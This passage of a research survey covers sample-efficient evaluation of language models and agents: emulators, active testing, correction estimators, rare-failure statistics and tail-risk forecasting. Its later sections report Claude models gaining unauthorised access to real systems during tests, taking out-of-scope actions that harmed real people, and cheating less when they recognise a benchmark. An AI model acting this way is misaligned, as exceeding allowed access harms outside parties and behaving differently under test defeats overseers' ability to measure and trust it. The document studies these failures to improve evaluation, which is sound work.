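| Earlier models' scores | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Tuned text embeddings | 7.3 points | 5.6 points |
| Raw text embeddings | 10.6 points | 9.2 points |
| No emulator, plain average | – | 6.7 points |

The source of the kernel mattered much more than the rule for choosing questions. With a text-based kernel, the selection rule increased the average error, perhaps because the questions that looked informative under that kernel were not. These results are for one model, and each entry in the middle column comes from a single run per benchmark, so small differences mean little.

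In ProEval's main result, its method needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than its competitors to come within 1 point of the true rate. This result comes from the same model on four of the benchmarks, with the kernel based on earlier scores. One or two questions were often enough, but so few reveal little about a new model, so most of the information came from earlier models' scores. In a live evaluation, the evaluator also couldn't tell when the error had fallen below 1 point.

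### When the new model is unlike the old ones

ProEval assumes that the score functions of the new model and the earlier ones are all random draws from one Gaussian process. Huang and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, ProEval's estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the estimate computed with the true kernel. The theorem does not cover a model whose score function comes from a different process.

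Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between these two estimates. They describe it as informative if the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of questions, which they think can happen during development, when every saved version of a model counts separately. But with 1,000 pass-or-fail questions, ten of them tested, and 95% confidence, the bound needs about a million earlier models to fall below 100 percentage points. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose and rely on their experiments.

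A kernel calculated from a few models can also represent only a few independent patterns of strengths and weaknesses, and fifteen earlier models provide at most 14. If the new model's mistakes follow some other pattern, the emulator can't reproduce them, however many questions the model answers.

To reduce this risk, ProEval groups models by their results on other benchmarks and uses only those in the new model's group. If the group has fewer than three models, it gives no estimate. Unsuitable earlier models can increase the error up to 100-fold. In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted each other's failure rates to within 1 point, but predictions based on the smaller Gemma 3 12B were off by more than 10 points. Predictions based on Gemini 3 Pro were off by more than 7 points, so models from the same company are not always good predictors of each other.

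However, the rule can group a new model only if that model already has results on other benchmarks. For a model with no results, ProEval uses every earlier model, without this check. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) instead estimates how reliable each prediction is, using features of the benchmark and the model and the disagreement between several predictors.

### Searching for failures

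The same emulator can help find questions that the model will probably fail. ProEval considers only questions whose predicted failure score, plus a margin for uncertainty, exceeds a threshold. Among these, it tests the one with the largest posterior variance, so that it doesn't keep finding the same kind of failure.

With raw text embeddings, 48% of the questions it chose from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, made Gemini 2.5 Flash fail, compared with 17% of randomly selected questions. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the rates were 30% and 7%. Text similarity worked quite well for finding failures, although it was poor for estimating the average. A search only has to rank questions roughly, so it can still work when all the predictions are too high or too low, which would bias an average. The failures it found were somewhat less varied than those from random selection.

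ProEval can also prompt a language model, with likely failures as examples, to write new, harder questions. On GSM8K-style problems, these questions caused failures in 21% to 31% of attempts, compared with 7% for a generator without examples. The gain was smaller and less consistent on StrategyQA-style questions, where the generator without examples already reached 30%.

### Weights that protect the estimate

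An evaluator can use a surrogate to choose questions without relying on its predictions for the final score. If a surrogate flags 200 of 1,000 questions as likely failures, and the evaluator draws each flagged question with four times the probability of an unflagged one, half of the draws will be flagged questions. If the model fails 50% of the flagged questions and 5% of the others, its true failure rate is 14%, but 27.5% of the draws will be failures.

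Importance weights correct for this. If *q*(*x*) is the probability of drawing question *x* from a pool of *N*, its result gets the weight

1/(*N* × *q*(*x*))

which is 0.4 for flagged questions and 1.6 for the others. The weighted average is 14%, as it should be, and its variance is 30% lower than with uniform random sampling.

Now suppose that the surrogate is completely wrong, and the model fails 5% of the flagged questions and 50% of the others. The true failure rate is 41%. The weights prevent bias, so the weighted average is still 41% on average, but its variance is about twice as large as with uniform sampling. The evaluator therefore needs about twice as many runs to get the same precision.

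Active testing applies this idea to choosing which questions to label when reliable labels cost more than the model's answers. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model as the surrogate. The surrogate is given a few labelled examples, predicts the label of every question once, and is not updated. The method uses no kernel or distance. It favours questions on which the tested model's predictions differ from the surrogate's, then applies importance weights adapted to sampling without replacement.

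They tested versions of Llama 2 on four text-classification datasets with up to 400 labels. The median reduction in squared error compared with uniform sampling was 32%, which would reduce the error in the score itself by about 18%. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a model ten times larger. Estimates taken directly from the surrogate's predictions were usually much worse than the weighted estimates.

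The method failed when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the testing of a similar model on movie reviews. Many labels in that dataset were wrong. A strong surrogate predicts almost no loss on an easy review, so the method rarely selects it and gives it a large weight when it does. If the label is wrong, the loss is also large. The problem disappeared when Berrada and colleagues removed the suspicious reviews.

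Simpler surrogates may not help. Huang and colleagues also tried active testing with logistic regressions and random forests on their nine benchmarks. With importance weights for drawing without replacement, the average error was about 8 points, compared with 6.7 for random sampling.

### Corrections from a random sample

Another form of protection is to choose the questions at random and use the surrogate only to adjust the result. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, call their version AIPW, for augmented inverse propensity weighting. With *n* tested questions out of *N*, the estimate is

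average score + (1 − *n*/*N*) × (average prediction for untested questions − average prediction for tested questions)

For example, suppose a model passes 60 of 100 randomly chosen questions from a benchmark of 1,000. If the average prediction is 64% for the tested questions and 60% for the others, the tested questions were probably a little easier. The untested questions make up 0.9 of the benchmark, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 0.9 × 4, or 56.4%. If every prediction were 20 points higher, the estimate would not change, because the difference would still be 4 points.

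The method of Wu and colleagues, called Factorized Active Querying, combines both kinds of protection. It describes each model and each question by a short list of numbers, estimated from earlier results, and two questions are similar if their lists are similar. Each round draws one question, at first favouring those that reveal the most about the new model and later those with a predicted pass rate close to 50%. A round that draws question *x* contributes

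average prediction for all questions + (actual score − predicted score)/(*N* × *q*(*x*))

and the final estimate is the average over rounds. By default, 5% of the draws ignore the predictions and are uniform. This keeps every weight at or below 20, which limits the damage from one very bad prediction.

Wu and colleagues tested the method using the results of 4,400 models on 21,600 questions. They used the older half of the models as history and the newer half as test cases. With complete history, uniform sampling needed four to five times as many questions as the method to produce equally narrow intervals, and the strongest alternative needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many. The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, falling short by less than 1 percentage point at the smallest budgets. Coverage did not vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy.

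The savings remained substantial when the history contained only 12% of the results, but were small when it contained 0.1%. On a benchmark with no history, where the method relied on embeddings and results from another benchmark, the gain over uniform sampling was at most 32%. The test may also favour the method, because many public models are modified versions of the same few base models. With a new kind of model, the guarantee would still hold, but the method might not produce the same savings.

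### Deciding when to stop

The methods so far need a budget in advance. In *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator instead chooses how narrow the estimate's 95% interval must be. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than that width and the estimate has changed by at most half a point over a recent stretch of questions.

BayesAME measures the distance between two questions by the average squared difference between earlier models' scores on them. For pass-or-fail scores, this is the share of earlier models that passed only one of the two questions. The method uses a squared-exponential kernel, so the correlation between two questions falls as the distance between them grows. It groups questions that have identical score histories across the earlier models. If many questions share a history, it chooses questions at random and corrects the sample average,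 much as AIPW does. It uses active selection only when almost every question has a unique history.

Cordero Encinar and colleagues replayed the method on seven benchmarks with 44 to 448 models each, and repeated every replay with 200 random seeds. The new models were either a random selection or the ten strongest. In the second setup, the history excluded the next-best 20% to create a gap in ability. The table shows the sum of the errors over all sample sizes, with more weight on large samples, when half of the available earlier models serve as history. Lower values are better. IRT stands for item response theory, the educational-testing approach behind PromptEval.

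| Benchmark and kind of score | New models | Random average | AIPW | BayesAME | ProEval | IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pass or fail | Random | 76 | 67 | 62 | 96 | 90 |
| GPQA, pass or fail | Strongest | 82 | 73 | 69 | 418 | 91 |
| MMLU-Pro, pass or fail | Random | 40 | 31 | 30 | 96 | 46 |
| MMLU-Pro, pass or fail | Strongest | 45 | 38 | 37 | 702 | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro, probabilities | Random | 28 | 17 | 13 | 83 | 66 |
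| MMLU-Pro, probabilities | Strongest | 41 | 31 | 27 | 571 | 311 |

ProEval did worse than the plain random average in 23 of the 24 comparisons in the full study. The comparison is not entirely fair, because ProEval ran without its abstention rule and is designed for very small samples. But even with large samples, its estimate may not converge to the true score, because it averages the emulator's predictions for all questions, including those the model has already answered. BayesAME uses the actual results for those questions.

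The last two rows use the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This probability carries more information than a pass or fail, but it isn't always available. Cordero Encinar and colleagues also tried adding text embeddings to the kernel and saw no clear improvement, which fits the poor results for embeddings in the ProEval study.

### Models stronger than the earlier ones

Evaluators most need predictions for new frontier models, which are often stronger than any model in the stored results. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks and concluded that benchmark prediction "fails just when it is most needed". A simple baseline beat most of the methods. It tests the new model on random questions and predicts the full score using a regression fitted to earlier models' results. But for models stronger than the earlier ones, errors grew markedly, and few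 methods beat the average score on a random sample of questions. AIPW did so consistently, although its gains were modest and depended on how similar the new model was to the earlier ones.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, got better results with a kernel over models instead of questions. With pass-or-fail scores, two models are similar if they answered many of the same questions correctly. If they share 30 correct answers, for example, the kernel value is (30 + 1)², or 961. With 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, this method improved on several existing ones, but it did less well with very few earlier models. Any regression of this kind also has to extrapolate if a new model scores higher than all the earlier ones.

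Another limitation of item response theory is that it usually describes a model by one or a few ability scores. Cordero Encinar and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jiang and colleagues that questions the theory's use for AI, and note that reliable estimates require results from hundreds or even thousands of earlier models. *Enough is enough*, a forum post on benchmark precision, points out that the information from separate questions can be added together only if ability is the only reason their results are correlated. Real benchmark data violate this condition, so the usual formula makes the ability estimate look more precise than it is.

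The *BayesAME* paper, partly a reply to Zhang and colleagues, reports that careful selection beats random selection and that an evaluator can reliably improve on the plain average. BayesAME's error measure was 10% to 63% lower than the plain average's in all 24 comparisons, including for the strongest models.

The two papers' results conflict less than this suggests. On pass-or-fail scores for the strongest models, BayesAME's error was only 1% to 7% lower than AIPW's, and it chose its questions at random on four of the six benchmarks. Active selection helped more with probability scores or a varied history. An evaluator with only pass-or-fail results for a new frontier model can therefore get most of the available benefit from a random sample with a correction.

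### Earlier configurations as the history

These studies predict scores for new models, but an evaluator can also use early results from a campaign as the history for later configurations. For example, running 100 configurations on 200 tasks each would take 20,000 runs. The evaluator could instead run 20 well-spread configurations on all 200 tasks and the other 80 on 50 random tasks each, which takes 8,000 runs. If a configuration passes half the tasks, a plain average over 50 tasks estimates its score on all 200 with a standard error of 6.1 points. If predictions from the first 20 configurations have a correlation of 0.7 with the actual results, an AIPW correction reduces this error to 4.4 points.

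Configurations of one model are probably more alike than different models are, which should improve the predictions. But a new scaffold or tool could change which tasks the agent fails. Past results would then help less, though the correction would still protect the estimate.

An extension of BayesAME learns correlations between several new models while testing them together. It first runs all of them on the same random 10% of the questions. For ten highly correlated models, it needed fewer questions than testing each model separately, but for ten randomly selected models it did slightly worse. The extension should therefore work better for variants of one agent than for a mixed group of systems.

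Both approaches need some tasks that many configurations have attempted. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) relaxes this requirement by comparing models through embeddings of their answers, so two models can contribute to a prediction even if they answered different questions.

### Space-filling designs on language models

None of these studies compares a Latin hypercube or maximin design with random sampling over the configurations of a language model. Bell and colleagues started from a Sobol sequence, but they tested image classifiers and did not compare the sequence with a random design. The closest evidence from language models comes from Zine and colleagues, who compared covering samples, and Xie and colleagues, who ran a prompt-screening experiment. In these two studies, the special designs did not consistently beat random ones.

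*BayesAME* includes a related test that selects questions instead of configurations. One method in the comparison, adapted from an older method called anchor points, spreads its chosen questions over the space of earlier models' results and uses each one to represent the questions closest to it. This method did worse than the plain random average in 23 of 24 comparisons. On GPQA with randomly selected new models, its error measure was 11 times that of the random average with pass-or-fail scores, but only 11% larger with probability scores.

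The weights may be part of the problem. If 50 questions have similar histories, one of them represents all 50, and a single unexpected result on that question moves the estimate as much as 50 results should. The test therefore doesn't rule out choosing configurations for good coverage, but it suggests that an evaluator who spreads tests by a learned distance should also include some randomly chosen ones, to correct the estimate if the distance is misleading.

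## Evidence from campaigns and deployment: cost, rare failures and untested conditions

A replay starts with a complete table of results, whereas in a real campaign evaluators have to choose which parts of the table to fill in. The evaluators described below chose mostly by judgement, within limits on money, time and safety, and their choices affected which failures they could find.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard could afford

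Kapoor and colleagues spread their 21,730 attempts over nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They picked the benchmarks from 30 candidates and prioritized configurations that would allow useful comparisons. Six benchmarks had one scaffold each, and three had two.

The researchers did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on the web-navigation benchmark Online Mind2Web because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000, half as much as the whole campaign. They tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. The average evaluation cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on this one. This gap in the data is not random, because the missing results are for the most expensive model on the most expensive benchmark. The researchers also discarded one scaffold's results, which they had already paid for, after finding in the logs that its prompt contained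 examples from the benchmark it was being tested on.

More reasoning effort did not reliably improve accuracy, which stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons, against 18 expected from coin tosses. The paper's abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. The high setting for Anthropic's models was only 4,096 tokens, so the effect of a much larger allowance remains untested here.

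Specialised scaffolds beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another, although the general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper. The paper also cites a ninefold cost difference between two scaffolds, $171 for SeeAct and $1,577 for BrowserUse, with accuracies 2 points apart. But SeeAct ran GPT-5 and BrowserUse ran Claude Sonnet 4, so the scaffold's effect on cost can't be separated from the model's.

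### How institutes and laboratories choose configurations

Outside evaluators may have little time to vary configurations. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses frontier models, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It ran a small number of tasks and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR notes in its summary that its later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 used an early snapshot of the model.

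Safety evaluators often deliberately choose a permissive configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes agent tests run without the additional safeguards that the company uses in production. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos, the less restricted version. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK institute AISI, reports that the institute gave agents internet access in its cybersecurity tests to match the tools an attacker would have.

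These evaluators test one corner of the configuration space instead of spreading their runs over it. If every extra tool and every missing safeguard can only make the system more dangerous, that corner is the worst case, and one test there bounds the risk of every other configuration. This monotonicity assumption can fail, as it did in the Lean experiment, where adding the drafting tool lowered the score of agents that already had feedback. A test at the corner also can't show how the system behaves on average in ordinary use.

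### Space-filling sweeps for speed and load

Space-filling designs are a standard option in at least one tool for testing language models. NVIDIA's *Space-filling sweeps (Sobol, Latin Hypercube)* explains how to use them in AIPerf, which measures how fast a model's server responds under load. One example varies the number of simultaneous requests, the request rate, and the input and output lengths. It runs 64 Sobol points three times each, for 192 runs, whereas a grid with five levels per factor has 625 points. The documented saving of about 70% counts each grid point only once. Running each grid point three times would take 1,875 runs, so the Sobol design needs about 90% fewer runs.

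The documentation also recommends running the same Sobol points on two versions of the software, so that the comparison is paired. All four factors in the example are numbers with known ranges, which is the case the theorems about these designs cover. The sweeps measure speed and load, though, so they are not evidence that the designs work for evaluating an agent's behaviour.

### How often a campaign misses a rare failure

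If 1% of configurations always fail, as in the earlier illustration, a random sample of 100 configurations has about a 37% chance of including none of them. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of 299. In general, an evaluator needs about 3/*p* independent tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability *p*.

For a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, this means 30,000 runs. The 20,000 runs in the earlier illustration would miss it 14% of the time. If no failure appears in 20,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 6,700. A system that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 150 times a day.

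These figures assume that every run has the same independent chance of failing. Suppose instead that the failure occurs only in 1% of configurations, and in 1% of the runs with those configurations. The average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of missing the failure depends on how the evaluator divides the runs among configurations.

| Use of 20,000 runs | Chance of seeing no failure |
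|---|---|
| 100 configurations, 200 runs each | 42% |
| 1,000 configurations, 20 runs each | 16% |
| 20,000 configurations, one run each | 14% |

An evaluator looking for failures should therefore use many configurations, unless each one is expensive to set up.

The evaluator also has to recognise a failure when it occurs. If a judge model wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, it will raise about 20 false alarms in 20,000 runs, compared with an average of two real failures. People would have to check every flagged run and would still miss any failures the judge did not flag.

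Evenly spaced points can miss a small failure region. In a 10-by-10 grid over temperature and token budget, with both ranges scaled to length 1, a circle of radius 0.07 fits between four neighbouring points without touching any of them. If the system fails only inside that circle, the grid misses the failure every time, however many tasks the system attempts at each point. The circle covers 1.5% of the square, so 100 random points would miss it only 21% of the time. The gaps are much larger with five factors, where any 100-point design leaves some configuration at least 0.29 from the nearest tested one. Using a new randomised design in each campaign avoids leaving the same gaps untested every time.

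### Importance sampling for rare outputs

A model can respond safely to a prompt thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

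Sampling that much is expensive, so they used importance sampling, the idea behind the question weights in the previous section. They draw answers from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer to undo the change. With *k* answers *x*<sub>i</sub>, the estimated probability of harm is

(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) × *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)/*q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)

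where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, *p* is the answer's probability under the real model, and *q* is its probability under the altered one.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the real model's answers is harmful, and that the alteration makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, so that 1 in 10 of the altered model's answers is harmful. Each harmful answer then gets a weight of 0.001. Out of 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of 13% of that value. A sample of 500 answers from the real model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

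Angell and colleagues alter the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They calculate the vector from the average difference between the activations for safe and unsafe examples. Adding a large vector produces more harmful answers, but the real model may almost never give those answers. The weights then vary enormously, and a few answers can dominate the estimate. To limit this, the researchers can blend the altered model with the real one, or use the altered model only for the first few tokens. The measured saving was 10- to 20-fold, far less than in the idealised example.

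The probability of a rare failure also depends heavily on wording. The researchers had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and the estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Prompts with similar average accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to produce a rare failure.

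The method needs the model's weights, and the study covered only single answers from models without a reasoning phase. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses internal activations, with adaptive sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies models without using their internals. Its method found prompts that made ten open-weight and two frontier models use extreme amounts of resources, and it estimated how often prompts from a reference distribution would do so.

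### Extrapolating from the tail

Another approach is to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test at all. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
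2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores, and fit a straight line to the relation between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment.

A straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 1 in a million and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then −log *p* in base 10 falls from 6 to 4. The tenfold increase has multiplied it by two thirds.

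| Prompts | −log *p* of the riskiest | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Small errors grow as the forecast extends further along the line. If the true figure for 1,000 prompts were 1 in 20,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1 in 160.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk over 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated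 the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues can replace this proxy with their own estimates of harm. They predicted the worst risk among unseen prompts quite accurately from 30% of their reworded requests. However, they split the rewordings at random, so many of the unseen prompts were closely related to prompts in the test set.

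The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, and it is hard to check whether the linear trend holds that far.

### Conditions outside the design

Both methods assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, but note that attackers may adapt and people may use a model in new settings. OpenAI's method of simulating deployment with realistic prompts partly addresses this problem, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, it loses precision as events become rare. Long conversations are harder still, because importance sampling would need a simulated user to write each next message, and the weights from all the turns are multiplied together,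 so the result would probably vary even more.

An emulator gives little warning about such conditions. A configuration far from all the tested ones has almost no correlation with them, so the data barely affect the prediction, which returns to the prior mean. In the earlier temperature example with a length-scale of 0.3, the prediction is 52.6 at a temperature of 1.4. At a temperature of 2 it is 50.0, the prior mean, with a standard error of 10.0. If the model wrote nonsense there and scored 0, the prediction would be five standard errors too high.

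The emulator's wide error bar outside the tested region shows that it has no information there, but the bar's width comes from the prior variance, which the evaluator estimated inside the tested region. ProEval (Huang and colleagues) likewise falls back on the earlier models' average when a question is unrelated to any tested one.

Sometimes the untested condition is a combination that nobody meant to create. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A covering array would have included this combination if the evaluators had listed "has internet access" and "is told it has internet access" as separate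 factors, but they had no reason to do so because they believed that the two always matched.

The rate of such incidents depends heavily on which runs one counts. The first three came from a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about, a rate of about 1 in 120 million.

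Similar failures were common under other conditions. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and had no cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. If the runs were independent, ten under those conditions would have shown the problem about 90% of the time. The model and task differed from those in the other incidents, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but a few runs under the right conditions can clearly reveal more than millions under others.

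AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after the incident, then tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs as they happen.

Some stages of a model's development and use also go untested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version before release can't catch failures that occur earlier, while a company is developing a model or using it internally. Apollo, which hopes to become an embedded evaluator, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

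### When a model recognises the test

A test can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

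A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for a link between this awareness and behaviour in its own audits, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results. A judge with access to readouts of the model's internal state connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Claude Opus 5. The published results do not show how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

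A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task with a tempting shortcut and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
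| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line, the newer model's cheating rate appears to be 46 points lower than the older model's, but the difference is 23 points without it. Comparing two models under identical test conditions therefore does not cancel the bias if one of them reacts more strongly to being tested. The post describes its results as very tentative, and this comparison comes from a single environment.

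More runs cannot remove this kind of bias. Suppose that a model cheats 7% of the time when it classifies the situation as a test and 34% of the time otherwise, and that it classifies 90% of test runs but 10% of real runs as tests. The measured cheating rate will be about 10%, while the rate in real use will be about 31%. Going from 200 runs to 20,000 reduces the standard error from 2.1 points to 0.2, but the estimate stays about 22 points too low. A space-filling design doesn't help either, because every configuration in it is part of the test.

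Simulated tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in deployment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation, and attacked them. Such a model might behave better if it believed the people were real. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

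An evaluator can measure part of the problem by making signs of a test a factor in the design and running the same tasks with and without them. A large difference in scores suggests that they may not carry over to real use, but a small difference doesn't establish that they will, because a model may recognise the test even without the added signs. To find the actual failure rate, the evaluator also needs records of how the system behaves in deployment.
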